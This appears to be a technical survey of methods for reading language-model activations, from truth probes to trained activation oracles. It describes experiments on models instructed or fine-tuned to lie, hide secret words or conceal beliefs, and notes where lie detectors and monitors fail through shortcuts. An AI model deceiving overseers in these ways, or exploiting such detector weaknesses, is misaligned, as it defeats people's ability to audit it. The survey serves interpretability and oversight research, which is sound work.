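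In the middle layers, the labelled probes usually tracked the correct answer regardless of the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer at which a probe's lead over chance was at least 95 per cent of the best layer's lead. For example, if the best layer scores 0.90 on Alice's easy questions and chance is 0.50, they would use the first layer to score at least 0.88. The rule requires no labels from Bob's prompts, though they based it partly on their results on those prompts.

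They also tried to detect Bob's prompts without deciding what was true. They recorded the probe outputs at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how unusual the outputs on a new question were by comparison. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. The method did worse on the datasets where the model had barely learned Bob's rule, which suggests that it mostly responded to the change in behaviour rather than to Bob's name.

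These results are encouraging for ordinary training, but the test was fairly easy. The models had learned many of the correct answers before anyone introduced Bob, and fine-tuning trained only a small LoRA adapter. When Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights instead, the best method's share fell from 76 to 69 per cent on the models they compared. Bob's rules were also much simpler than a person's beliefs about the world.

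### What a single direction can report

As the margin bound suggests, a probe with one output can sometimes be trained on very little data. Burns and colleagues sometimes found a useful direction from a single pair of texts, although the results varied widely between datasets. A thousand true and false sentences about cities are also easy to write.

A truth probe can only assess a statement that somebody has already written down, so a probe for the SmartVault could never report a tunnel that nobody had thought of. Burns and colleagues add that the network must be evaluating the statement for the probe to work, and it isn't clear when networks do. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) shows that some open models can reliably mislead people without stating anything false, so even a perfect truth probe would miss some deception.

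### Trained liars and role-play, 2025 and 2026

Researchers still disagree about whether one truth direction works across subjects. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that, in three small models, probes trained on one task often failed on others. Probes with more similar directions transferred better (correlation 0.59). In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), by contrast, probes trained on simple statements also worked on logical transformations of such statements and on question-answering tasks.

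Much of the recent work tests probes on models that lie. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) compared detectors on 31 models instructed to lie and on 13 that they had fine-tuned to hide something, such as a belief that the user is female. Two of the detectors were probes. One was a linear probe from 2025 by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, trained on the contrast between honest and deceptive instructions. The other reads the activation at the model's answer to the follow-up question "Did you lie?". The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on lies and on honest replies, so guessing gives 0.5.

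| Probe | Instructed to lie | Fine-tuned to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Honest and deceptive instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Part of the first probe's drop comes from its threshold. Its AUROC on the fine-tuned models was still 0.75, so it tended to rank lies above honest replies, but the threshold chosen on ordinary text no longer separated them. Cooney and colleagues also found a calibration error in the code behind the 2025 probe. Correcting it lowered the share of deceptive replies caught with 1 per cent false alarms from the reported 96 per cent or more to 73.2 per cent.

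Some earlier results may also be wrong because the models tested might not have been lying. A model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green would not be lying if it had come to represent the sky as green, or had only learned to repeat the claim automatically. Cooney and colleagues examined seven existing families of such models and found limited evidence that the models held beliefs contrary to what they said. For their own models, the researchers kept only replies whose written reasoning showed the hidden belief. They recognise that this is circular, because confirming a belief is itself a form of lie detection, so their tests contain only lies that some method can already detect. This partly explains why a language model that read the reasoning scored 0.82.

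von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked at role-play. They had three models answer questions as a normal assistant and as characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and kept only questions with well-established answers that the assistant got right. A probe could separate the two sets of answers by recognising the character's instructions, so they also placed the true and the false answer after the same instructions. Another test made the false answer follow a formatting rule and the true answer break it. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

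| What the probe trained on | Each answer with its own instructions | Both with the character's instructions | Formatting test |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| 129,776 truthful and dishonest replies | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Facts, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

A score near 0 on the formatting test means that the probe ranked obedient answers as true and disobedient ones as false. The probe with by far the most training data had the lowest score on this test. The probe in the last row, designed by von Klinski and colleagues, was trained on simple facts from only three topics, but in a third of its examples the system prompt required the wrong answer. In those examples the true answer was the disobedient one, so the probe could not use obedience as a substitute for truth.

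The probe's perfect score on the formatting test is unsurprising, because the researchers designed the training data to remove formatting as a shortcut. Its score of 0.976 on role-play is better evidence, since it had never trained on any of the characters. Other shortcuts probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on the formatting test and two similar ones, but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character's instructions.

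## Reporters that answer in sentences, 2024

All the probes described so far choose from labels that someone fixed in advance. A probe for an assistant's tone can output "sarcastic" only if a researcher thought of sarcasm and collected examples of it. The logit lens, introduced in 2020, avoided the fixed list by reusing part of the target network. The network's last step multiplies its final activation by a large matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. As Barez and colleagues explain, the logit lens applies that matrix to activations from earlier layers, without training or labels. But it produces only single tokens, which mostly reflect what the network is likely to output next, and it relies on the middle layers encoding information the same way as the last one.

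In early 2024, two research groups instead used the whole network as the reporter. A language model can already write about almost anything, so they inserted an activation into a new prompt and had the network describe it in words.

### Asking a network to describe its own activation

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, and Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, use the same basic procedure:

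1. Run the target network on a text and save one activation, h.
2. Write a second prompt that contains a placeholder, such as "The largest city in x".
3. Run the network on the second prompt, and at a chosen layer replace the activation at the placeholder with f(h).
4. Let the network continue writing.

If the same network does both runs, f can leave h unchanged, but if a different network does the second run, f can be a learned map between the two networks.

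In the example, h might come from the word "States" in a sentence about the United States, and the answer counts as correct if "New York City" appears within 20 tokens. Ghandeharioun and colleagues also had Vicuna 13B, an open chat model, describe its own activations at the end of "Diana, Princess of Wales". It wrote about a country in the United Kingdom when given activations from the first two layers, about a royal title when given those from the fourth, and about Diana herself when given those from the sixth. A probe could have shown this progression only if someone had guessed the intermediate stages and trained it to detect them.

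SelfIE reads activations from LLaMA-2-70B-Chat. Its prompt contains five placeholders, all filled with the same activation, and starts the model's reply with a statement that it will summarise the message. In a test on text-based games, the reporter was right 60 to 80 per cent of the time, depending on the layer, at identifying which of two states an object was in. SelfIE used no labelled examples and was about as accurate as a linear probe trained on 100.

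With either method, part of the answer may come from somewhere other than the activation. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the layers after the insertion can add information. For example, if an activation identifies only the United States, the network can still answer "New York City" using geography it learned in training.

### Where untrained reading fails

When Chen and colleagues asked for one of two options, smaller models more often gave some other answer. The 70-billion-parameter model did so 4 per cent of the time, the 13-billion model 18 per cent and the 7-billion model 27 per cent.

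The length, or scale, of the inserted vector matters too. In *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) note that a small change in scale can produce a fluent explanation with no basis in the activation, and that the right scale differs from one activation to the next. They tested the untrained method on Llama 3.1 8B with activations for tens of thousands of Wikipedia topics. Even with six scales to choose from, the description was closest to the correct topic only 1.3 per cent of the time.

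Both the source of the activation and the layer where it is inserted can cause problems. *Superscopes* (2025) reports that these methods rarely succeed on MLP outputs, and proposes amplifying the vector before inserting it. When the vector is inserted at a late layer, the earlier layers still process the letter "x". Later tokens can attend to "x" at those layers, and Ghandeharioun and colleagues suspect that this contaminates longer answers.

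Barez and colleagues give the more general explanation that the inserted activation is out of distribution. The network was not trained with vectors from its own middle layers in place of words.

### Latent Interpretation Tuning

The obvious remedy is to train the network on this task. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) did this in *LatentQA* with a method they call Latent Interpretation Tuning. They obtained activations paired with questions and answers by generating text whose relevant properties they already knew.

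The researchers wrote a few instructions by hand, and OpenAI's o1-preview model generated thousands more. Some set a goal, such as evoking "a brief sense of triumphant hubris" in the next reply. Others assigned a persona or supplied facts to use in the answer.

The same model expanded each instruction into a dialogue. In the hubris example, a user asks for thoughts on setting ambitious goals, and the assistant boasts that it surpassed its last goal. The user's message must not hint at the instruction.

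o1-preview then wrote questions about the assistant's behaviour. Some ask the reader to describe the behaviour, and others ask what follows from it, such as how the assistant would talk about past difficulties. The prompt forbids questions that give away their answers. The finished dataset has 16,732 examples, of which 8,703 concern supplied facts, 4,670 goals and 3,359 personas.

The target network, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, processes the text, and software records its activations at layer 15. In many examples the reporter gets the activations from the conversation but not those from the instruction. Otherwise it could learn to read the instruction's words directly from the residual stream, an early form of the text inversion problem. The conversation's activations still contain traces of the instruction because attention carries information forward to later positions.

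**Training the reporter.** The reporter starts as a copy of the target network. The recorded activations, typically around 50 positions of 4,096 numbers each, replace the placeholders at layer 0, and the question follows as ordinary text. Training adjusts a LoRA adapter of rank 32 to minimise

loss = −log P(a | H, q)

where a is the answer that o1-preview wrote. Pan and colleagues tried 25 combinations of layers. Reading from layer 15 and inserting at layer 0 gave the lowest test loss, 1.013, while inserting at layer 30 raised it to 1.269. Early insertion leaves the reporter more layers in which to process the activation.

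As with the Sydney sentence, the labels describe the text, not the network's representation of it. *LatentQA* calls the data "pseudo-labeled" in its conference abstract.

### Hidden personas and simple facts

In the first test, a hidden system prompt told the target network to pretend to be one of 25 people or characters. The reporter received only activations from the user's messages and had to answer questions about the assistant, such as what its most famous discovery was. GPT-4 then matched the answers to a name on the list. If the match was wrong, the method was given another conversation from a set of five.

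The reporter scored 100 per cent on a mixed list of names and 92 per cent on a harder list of scientists. GPT-4 scored 2.7 and 18.7 points lower when it read the conversations themselves, including the assistant's replies but not the system prompt. SelfIE, which is untrained, scored 76 and 77 points lower than the reporter. Five random guesses among 25 names would succeed about 18 per cent of the time, so SelfIE probably did little better than guessing. When the target and reporter each had one billion parameters, the reporter's scores fell to 30 and 12 per cent.

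The user's messages were the same for every persona, so the reporter can't have inferred the answer from them. It must have used information that attention carried over from the system prompt, which could be a representation of how the assistant was going to behave or just the persona's name.

In the second test, the reporter received the activation for a phrase such as "the World Cup winner Italy" and answered a factual question about it. None of these questions appeared in its training data. The table also includes the original Patchscopes results on GPT-J, an older model with six billion parameters. All figures are percentages.

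| Fact | Linear probe, GPT-J | Patchscopes, GPT-J | Patchscopes, Llama 3 8B | Trained reporter, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 17.7 | 51.0 | 24.3 | 86.9 |
| Country a food comes from | 5.1 | 63.8 | 36.2 | 68.9 |
| Athlete's position | 75.9 | 72.2 | 51.0 | 65.2 |
| Athlete's sport | 53.8 | 46.3 | 28.9 | 90.4 |
| Company behind a product | 58.9 | 63.2 | 28.0 | 71.5 |
| Star's constellation | 17.5 | 18.4 | 24.6 | 39.2 |
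| Average | 38.2 | 52.5 | 32.2 | 70.4 |

Pan and colleagues report a lead of 32 points over linear probes, but they took the probe scores from Ghandeharioun and colleagues, who had measured them on GPT-J. The comparison therefore mixes a difference between methods with a difference between networks. The probes also had very little data. Half of the twelve tasks in the original study had fewer than 40 examples, and a probe can't name a currency that is missing from its training set. The lead of 38 points over Patchscopes is better evidence for the value of training, since both methods read the same network. (The GPT-J scores for Patchscopes are generous, because an answer counted as correct if inserting the activation at any layer produced it.)

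The reporter also has an advantage over a probe because it can add facts from its own training to what it reads in the activation. Once it identifies Italy, for example, it can name the euro as the currency without reading that from the activation.

Pan and colleagues concede that the reporter may hallucinate, since there is no ground truth for what an activation represents. They reply that a hallucinating reporter couldn't score so well, and that theirs can also steer the target network. To steer it, they choose a question and the answer they want, calculate how the activations would have to change to make that answer more likely, and adjust the target's weights to match. Given pairs of sentences that differ in a stereotype, the steered network preferred the stereotyped sentence in 60.9 per cent of pairs, down from 64.3 per cent. The effect is small, but it suggests that the reporter responds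 to something the network uses. Even when the average score is good, a user can't tell from it which individual answers to trust, especially on questions that nobody can check.

### A reader from another model family

The reporter can be a different model from the target. Costarelli, Allen and Field (2024), in *Meta-Models*, trained Phi-2, a small language model from Microsoft, to read activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They call such a reader a meta-model. It receives activations sampled from every fourth layer and answers yes/no questions about the sentiment, emotion or language of the text. The researchers then asked it whether Llama was lying, which it had not been trained to judge.

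A reader trained on film-review sentiment alone reached about 75 per cent accuracy on lies, where guessing gives 50. Adding emotions and language identification to the sentiment data lowered accuracy to roughly chance. A reader trained on all four datasets did about ten points worse than the one trained on sentiment alone. Language identification hurt accuracy when Phi-2 was the reader but helped when the reader was InternLM2.5, another chat model. Each score is an average of only two runs, so some of these differences may be noise.

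Costarelli and colleagues conclude that meta-models generalise better than probes, but their experiments don't include a probe on the same task. They also used prompts to make Llama lie, so the meta-model may have detected signs of those prompts instead of the lie. The results do show that a model from one family can learn to extract something useful from another family's activations, and that adding more kinds of question doesn't always help. Later work re-examined the effect of adding more kinds of question, using much larger training mixtures.

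### Why so large an output can be learned

A paragraph of 100 tokens from Qwen3-8B's vocabulary is one of about 10⁵¹⁸ possibilities. No classifier could have a row of weights for each, and 16,732 examples would cover almost none of them. A language model avoids this by choosing one token at a time:

P(a | H, q) = P(a₁ | H, q) × P(a₂ | a₁, H, q) × … × P(aₙ | a₁, …, aₙ₋₁, H, q)

The same weights compute every factor, however long the answer is. By contrast, the 622-million-weight linear map from one activation to Qwen's vocabulary outputs only one token, and researchers would have to train it from scratch on labelled activations. A language model has already learned a map of that size from ordinary text.

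Pretraining also taught the model which sentences are likely, and the question narrows these down further. Suppose the question is "How will the assistant speak?", the correct answer is "Like a pirate", and each word is one token. If every token in the vocabulary were equally likely, specifying three of them would take about 52 bits. Given the question, though, a model might assign "Like" a probability of one half, "a" four fifths, and "pirate" one in a thousand. The answer then takes only about 11 bits, and 10 of those are in the last word. Training therefore only has to teach the reporter how the activation should change the odds of "pirate".

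A copy of the target has a further advantage because it already represents information in much the same way. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, measured this advantage by training several models to describe what kind of text activates a given direction in Llama 3.1 8B. To grade a description, another model uses it to predict which tokens in a text will activate the direction. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activations, multiplied by 100. The reporters trained only on directions from a sparse autoencoder, so ordinary activations were out of distribution.

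| Reporter | Sparse-autoencoder directions | Ordinary activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, the target itself | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, a close relative | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, new input map | 39.5 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, input map aligned beforehand | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained, best of five scales | 36.4 | 43.3 |

On ordinary activations, the untrained copy did better than every trained reporter outside the 8B Llama family, although choosing the best of five descriptions inflates its score. The 70-billion-parameter model is far more capable, but its activations are wider, so it needs a linear map to convert its input. Training that map beforehand to match the two models' activations nearly tripled the score. Much of the difficulty one model has in reading another's activations therefore seems to come from converting them into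 its own format.

Pepper and colleagues provide the most striking evidence that the ability is mostly there already. They left Llama 3.1 8B completely unchanged and trained only a conversion applied to the activation before insertion:

f(h) = αh + b

Here α is a single number and b is a vector of 4,096 numbers, which makes 4,097 parameters, the same as a yes/no probe on an activation of that width. On the Wikipedia topics, this raised the share of correct identifications from 1.3 to 79.4 per cent.

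Replacing α with a full matrix of about 16.8 million weights raised it further to 93.7 per cent. On directions from sparse autoencoders, however, the full matrix overfitted, with a loss of 0.64 in training and 1.74 on held-out examples. Pepper and colleagues attribute the difference to the effective dimension of the inputs. About 200 directions account for over 90 per cent of the variation among the topic activations, whereas the autoencoder's directions span nearly the whole space.

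### Fluent answers without reading

A reporter that has learned which answers are likely can do fairly well without using the activation. It would write "Like a" whatever the activation contained, and training rewards it for those words as much as for any others.

In the experiment on autoencoder directions, the vector b accounts for about 85 per cent of the improvement in loss. Because b is the same for every activation, it can't convey anything about a particular one. Some of its benefit probably comes from moving activations into a range the model can read, but some must come from giving the model information about what a typical label looks like. A large drop in loss is therefore weak evidence that a reporter has learned to read activations.

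A strong prior can also outweigh real evidence. Suppose that, before receiving an activation, a reporter assigns a 90 per cent probability to the answer "the assistant is being helpful" and 10 per cent to "the assistant is misleading the user". An activation that favours the second answer by five to one raises its probability only to 36 per cent. Pan and colleagues' reporter always picks the most likely next token, so here it would output that the assistant is being helpful, with no sign of doubt.

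Chen and colleagues noticed early on that SelfIE tends to keep writing past the point where the activation has anything to contribute. An activation might yield "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction" when it represents only Mount Everest. They therefore give each token a relevancy score:

score = P(token | prompt, earlier tokens, h) − P(token | prompt, earlier tokens)

The second term comes from a run without the inserted activation. "Everest" should score high and "tourist attraction" low, because the reporter would probably have written "tourist attraction" without the activation. The score doesn't measure whether a word is correct, since an activation that the reporter misreads also changes the probabilities. Even if the network does represent the mountain as a tourist attraction, those words may score low because they were already likely without the activation.

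## Training reporters on a million varied questions, 2025 to 2026

Pan and colleagues had trained their reporter on 16,732 examples, all about instructions hidden in a prompt, and Costarelli and colleagues had found that adding other kinds of question could make a reporter worse. In December 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tested variety on a much larger scale, with about a million examples of very different kinds. They called their reporters activation oracles and wanted them to answer any question about an activation, including kinds not seen in training. They trained one each for Qwen3-8B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.3 70B and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5.

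### The prompt and the injection formula

A prompt for an activation oracle might consist of the words "Layer 18", three question marks and the question "Is this a positive sentiment?" Each question mark is a placeholder for one activation. The oracle's first two layers process the prompt as usual. Software then changes the residual stream at each placeholder to

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

where h is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder, v is the activation from the target network, and the bars stand for a vector's length. Dividing v by its length keeps only its direction. Multiplying by ‖h‖ then makes the inserted vector exactly as long as the one already there, so nobody has to search for the right scale, as the untrained methods required. The price is that the oracle never learns how long v was. If v is the difference between two activations, the oracle can read what kind of difference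 it is but not how big.

Pan and colleagues had replaced the placeholder's activation instead of adding to it. When Karvonen and colleagues tried this, the oracle's own activations at those positions grew during training, by a factor of 20 at the first layer and 100,000 at the second. Adding a vector of matched length solved the problem. Injecting after the second layer instead of the first did not change the training loss of the two smaller open models, but lowered it by about 10 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B.

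### Where a million answers come from

| Kind of example | Number | Typical question | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context prediction | 600,000 | Which tokens came before this? | The text itself |
| Yes/no classification | 336,000 | Is this statement true? | Seven existing labelled datasets |
| Hidden instructions | 64,000 | What is the assistant's tone? | A model that saw the instructions |

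Context prediction needs no labels, because the text itself contains the answers. Half of the texts are web pages and half are conversations with chatbots. The oracle receives either one activation or a run of consecutive ones, and must predict the passage just before or just after, which never overlaps with the positions it reads. Karvonen and colleagues give the length of these passages as 1 to 20 tokens in their main text and 1 to 50 in the appendix.

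This task provides far more training signal than the others. The yes/no answers amount to at most 336,000 bits. With the shorter range, the passages average 10.5 tokens, for a total of 6.3 million tokens. Even if each token carried only 2 bits beyond what a language model could guess, that would be 12.6 million bits, almost 40 times as much. But many of those bits are only about which words were in the text. Predicting earlier tokens from an activation is text inversion, so more than a quarter of all the examples train the oracle to use the shortcut that makes its answers hard to interpret.

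The classification questions cover truth, factual relations, sentiment, gender, entailment, named entities and tense. Two thirds of these examples give the oracle a single activation, because with a whole sequence it could solve many of the tasks by recovering the text. The activation comes from a random position one to five tokens before the end, because always using the same position had made the oracle brittle.

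The dataset contains about 65 million tokens. Training a rank-64 LoRA adapter on it took 10 hours on one H100, a data-centre GPU, for Qwen3-8B, and 90 GPU-hours on the newer H200 for Llama 3.3 70B. Training didn't require stored activations, because the oracle and the target are the same network apart from the adapter. Software switches the adapter off, runs the network on the text to get the activations, and switches the adapter back on. Using an oracle takes more computation than using a probe, however. Anthropic points out that the oracle has to run once for every token it writes, so answering one question about an activation takes more computation than producing the activation did.

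### Secrets that a model was trained to keep

The main tests used target networks that had been further fine-tuned to hide something. The oracles were trained only on activations from the original models.

The best known of these tests is Taboo, named after the party game. Cywiński and colleagues had fine-tuned 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B, each to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon" or "gold", without writing it. The fine-tuning data never contains the word, and 90 per cent of it is ordinary chat. An auditor sends the model the message "This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?", and the model doesn't reveal the word. The oracle receives the activations from this prompt and the question "What is the secret word in this text?"

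Karvonen and colleagues report that the oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method with access to the model's internals, which was based on the logit lens. Recovering the prompt wouldn't help the oracle, because the prompt doesn't contain the word.

A second group of models answers as if the user were a particular gender, but denies knowing the user's gender. The oracle identified the gender 97 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In the third test, Llama 3.3 70B follows an extra instruction that appears in its prompt in base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits. The oracle recovered this instruction in 59 per cent of cases, against 52 per cent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. But having the model continue a sentence such as "The secret is", which requires no access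 to internals, did better on this task.

The earlier scores came from Cywiński and colleagues, whose methods used up to four steps tuned to each task. The oracle needed one question, though the researchers wrote two versions of each question and used validation prompts to choose between them. For Taboo, a single activation from the start of the assistant's turn worked better than the whole prompt. It raised the score of an oracle trained only on the hidden-instruction data from 4.4 to 21.6 per cent, about the same as the full oracle's score with the whole prompt. An auditor who doesn't know the secret can't try several positions and keep the one that scores best.

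The last test was to identify what fine-tuning had changed in a model. The researchers trained copies of Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 9B on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, mixed in equal parts with ordinary chat. They then gave the original and fine-tuned models the same harmless request, for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. The oracle received the differences between the two models' activations over the first ten tokens and described what the "text" was about. An agent based on GPT-5, which could also question both models, read ten such descriptions and wrote a hypothesis about the change. Another model graded the hypothesis from 1 to 5.

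The oracle and an existing method for comparing models both scored about 2 out of 5, the grade for identifying the subject of the fine-tuning. The existing method needed roughly 100 trial runs to tune, while the oracle needed none, even though it had never trained on differences between activations. The tie doesn't show that the two are equally good, because both were probably close to the highest score possible on these models. Higher grades required the agent to notice that the model was misaligned, and only one of the six models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions at a significant rate.

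### More examples or more kinds of example

Karvonen and colleagues added the three kinds of data one after another and tested the results on twelve combinations of model and task. The full mixture did best in ten of them and was within the margin of error of the best in the other two. Since each addition also made the dataset larger, the gains could come from variety, quantity, or both.

Using Qwen3-8B, they separated the effects of variety and quantity by training two oracles on 400,000 examples each. The first oracle's examples were all hidden-instruction and classification questions with labelled answers. The second had only 160,000 of these, and its other 240,000 examples were context prediction. The second oracle did better on most of the tests. An oracle trained on the full million examples did better still, so quantity helped as well.

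Variety doesn't always help. The same researchers wrote roughly 180,000 yes/no questions about the features of sparse autoencoders, and had the oracle predict which texts activate a feature most. The oracle got better at describing those features but hardly improved on the auditing tasks, and sometimes got slightly worse, so they left this data out.

Varying the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, shows more directly how training selects among possible mappings. Unless the steps are so large or small that training fails, changing the rate doesn't alter the examples or the range of possible mappings. Yet an oracle trained only on hidden instructions identified the user's gender 91 per cent of the time with the best learning rate and 65 per cent with the second best. With the full mixture, scores were fairly stable across rates from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, probably because varied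 examples rule out more of the mappings that would fit a narrow dataset but fail elsewhere. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5, however, remained sensitive to the learning rate, and a change that improved its yes/no answers sometimes made its open-ended answers worse.

### Better questions about the network's own text

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues suspected in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) that the hidden-instruction questions were teaching oracles to guess. Training rewards the reporter for giving the most likely answer to a question even if the activation doesn't contain the answer.

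They replaced this dataset with questions about the target network's own reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took one of the target's chains of thought, cut it in two, and wrote a question about the second part. The answer was supposed to be hard to work out from the words of the first part but plausibly present in the target's activations on that part. Because the answer comes from what the network went on to write, the labels are now evidence about the network and not only about the text it was given.

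The researchers built AObench to compare training recipes. Its tests include Taboo, one in which the oracle predicts whether the network is about to revise its reasoning, and one that checks whether the oracle's answer changes when the same tokens come from different contexts. A score of 0 corresponds to guessing. They trained every oracle on Qwen3-8B with 50 million tokens.

| Training recipe | AObench score |
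|---|---|
| Original | 0.244 |
| Context prediction on the target's own text | 0.274 |
| New questions about reasoning | 0.310 |
| All changes together | 0.435 |

The researchers had expected more from the second row, since reading what the target is about to do should help the oracle predict the target's own words. They caution that the comparison isn't clean, because the new questions are also about text that the target wrote. They also found that with more training, the loss on context prediction keeps falling smoothly but the test results don't improve to match, perhaps because the oracle is only learning surface patterns.

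Bauer and colleagues tried training on one kind of task at a time and found that the oracle got worse at the earlier ones, so they recommend drawing at least a tenth of the data at every stage from other tasks. Reinforcement learning, with a language model judging the answers, improved some scores and lowered others. They couldn't get the judge to tell good answers from bad ones reliably, which is the labelling problem again. When they trained oracles on a single narrow question about a chain of thought, the oracles usually matched a linear probe but never clearly beat it. A probe also takes less compute, so it is the better choice for a question that someone has already fixed and labelled.

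They also suggest training on activations from fine-tuned models so that oracles get better at comparing models. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes an experiment with a similar idea, using copies of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned for Taboo, each with a secret word such as "moon". Every oracle had the same training data and settings, and only the model that supplied the activations changed. Oracles trained on a fine-tuned model's activations failed to name that model's secret word, and were usually confident in their wrong answers. An oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B's activations could still recover the word, and a linear probe could still find it inside the failing oracle.

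A likely explanation is that the secret is present in the activations whatever the text is about, but the correct training answers almost never mention it. Any tendency to write "moon" then raises the loss, so the oracle learns to suppress the word. Switching off the oracle's middle-to-late layers restored it, which fits this explanation and indicates that the oracle could represent the secret.

### One layer, five layers or all of them

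Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on activations from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the target network, one layer at a time. The oracles could also classify activations from one third and two thirds of the way through, which were not used in training. They did much worse with activations from the first tenth of the network. On the secret-keeping tasks, activations from the middle worked better than those from the three-quarter point.

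Bauer and colleagues tested more layers of Qwen3-8B and got the best results from layer 22 of 36, which scored 0.025 higher on AObench than layer 18. Providing layers 21 to 25 together gave a gain of 0.05 and helped most with comparing models. But five layers need five placeholders for every position, which lengthens the prompts and slows training. The researchers think a single layer about 65 per cent of the way through the model gives most of the gain.

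Doubling the inserted vector's length hardly changed the overall score, but it raised the score for avoiding invented details from 79 to 85 per cent. The formula becomes h′ = h + 2‖h‖ · v/‖v‖. If h and v are perpendicular, the target's activation then accounts for four fifths of the squared length at the placeholder instead of half.

In August 2026, Choi and colleagues at Transluce, a non-profit research organisation, published a method for training activation oracles on models with up to a trillion parameters. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes how it works for Qwen3.6-27B. The method feeds the activations from each layer of the target into the matching layer of the oracle, so one placeholder can hold activations from every layer, and each oracle layer receives them in a format it already uses. It then trains a rank-16 LoRA adapter for 4,500 steps to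 predict the target's behaviour and reconstruct its input text.

Even with all layers available, this oracle was a worse monitor than two alternatives. Its average AUROC was 0.796 on five tests, which included detecting flattery, lies and cheating on programming tasks. A more capable model that only read the conversation scored 0.828. The best result, 0.907, came from what the paper calls an observer, a new role that the target network itself learns to play alongside the user and the assistant. The observer can read the text and, through attention, draw on the activations of every layer at every earlier position.

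Larger models from other families, trained on the same questions and answers as the observer, scored only 0.684 and 0.647, so sharing the target's weights seems to help. The gap between the observer and the oracle is harder to interpret, because they received different inputs and trained on different questions. The observer scored 0.904 when half of its training questions were about what the assistant would do next and half were about hidden traits, compared with 0.878 and 0.890 when it trained on only one kind.

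### How few weights can change

The adapter that turns Qwen3-8B into an activation oracle has about 175 million trained weights. *Trained steering vectors may work as activation oracles*, a post about a smaller experiment, replaces the adapter with 72 fixed vectors, one added after the attention step and one after the MLP in each of the 36 layers. Each vector has 4,096 numbers, for a total of 294,912 trained numbers, about one six-hundredth as many as in the adapter. The training data was almost the same as for the original oracle.

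The small version came close to the full oracle on Taboo. It did clearly worse on PersonaQA, a test of facts the target had learned in fine-tuning, and was more sensitive to which text the activations came from. The vectors are the same for every input, so they can't contain an answer about any particular activation and can only change how the existing layers respond to it.

Pepper and colleagues trained only a scale and a bias, 4,097 numbers in total, in front of a frozen model. They compared this method with activation oracles that had a small rank-4 LoRA adapter and the same training data. To grade a description of a sparse-autoencoder feature, they had a model write texts that fit the description and counted how many activated the feature. The oracles scored 62.3 per cent, and the scale and bias scored 59.2 per cent.

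Training fewer parameters also made the reporter more reliable on unfamiliar activations. The table shows percentage scores for reporters trained on Wikipedia topics and tested on two sets of autoencoder features left out of training.

| What is trained | Trained numbers | Wikipedia topics | Features, first set | Features, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1.3 | 30.1 | 36.4 |
| Scale and bias | 4,097 | 79.4 | 39.3 | 47.0 |
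| Full matrix and bias | 16.8 million | 93.7 | 22.1 | 32.0 |

The full matrix does best on topics, so a held-out test on Wikipedia topics would have favoured it. But it does worst on features, where its results are worse than with no training.

A small adapter can produce better descriptions than the labels it was trained on. On Llama 3.3 70B, the best adapter's descriptions of autoencoder features scored 69.7 per cent, while the automatically generated training labels scored 50.0 per cent, or 60.4 with paraphrases to choose from. Pepper and colleagues compare this to fitting a line through noisy points, where the line can be closer to the truth than the points are. Training can average out random errors in this way, but not mistakes that all the labellers share.

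### What the frozen weights contribute

The number of trained weights limits how many different reporters training can produce. If each weight takes 16 bits, k weights allow at most 2¹⁶ᵏ reporters. The standard bound that required about 170 examples to pick one neuron out of a million also applies here. It gives the number of yes/no examples that is enough for 95 per cent confidence that a reporter that makes no mistakes in training will be wrong on at most 10 per cent of new examples from the same source.

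| Trained part | Bits | Examples for the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Scale and bias | about 66,000 | about 450,000 |
| 72 steering vectors | 4.7 million | about 33 million |
| Rank-64 LoRA adapter | 2.8 billion | about 19 billion |

Activation oracles train on a million examples, so this guarantee can't explain why they work. They must work mostly because of what the network could do before this training.

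But a small trained part doesn't make the reporter as a whole simple. Suppose a frozen network can already compute two answers to a question, D, what the target represents, and S, what a typical person would think. A single trained number s could then determine the output:

answer = s · D + (1 − s) · S

With s = 1 this is a direct translator, and with s = 0 it is a human simulator. Training one number produces either, although computing D or S may use billions of frozen weights. Real networks have no obvious switch like s, but the steering-vector result suggests that a few constant vectors can change how a network uses much of its existing computation.

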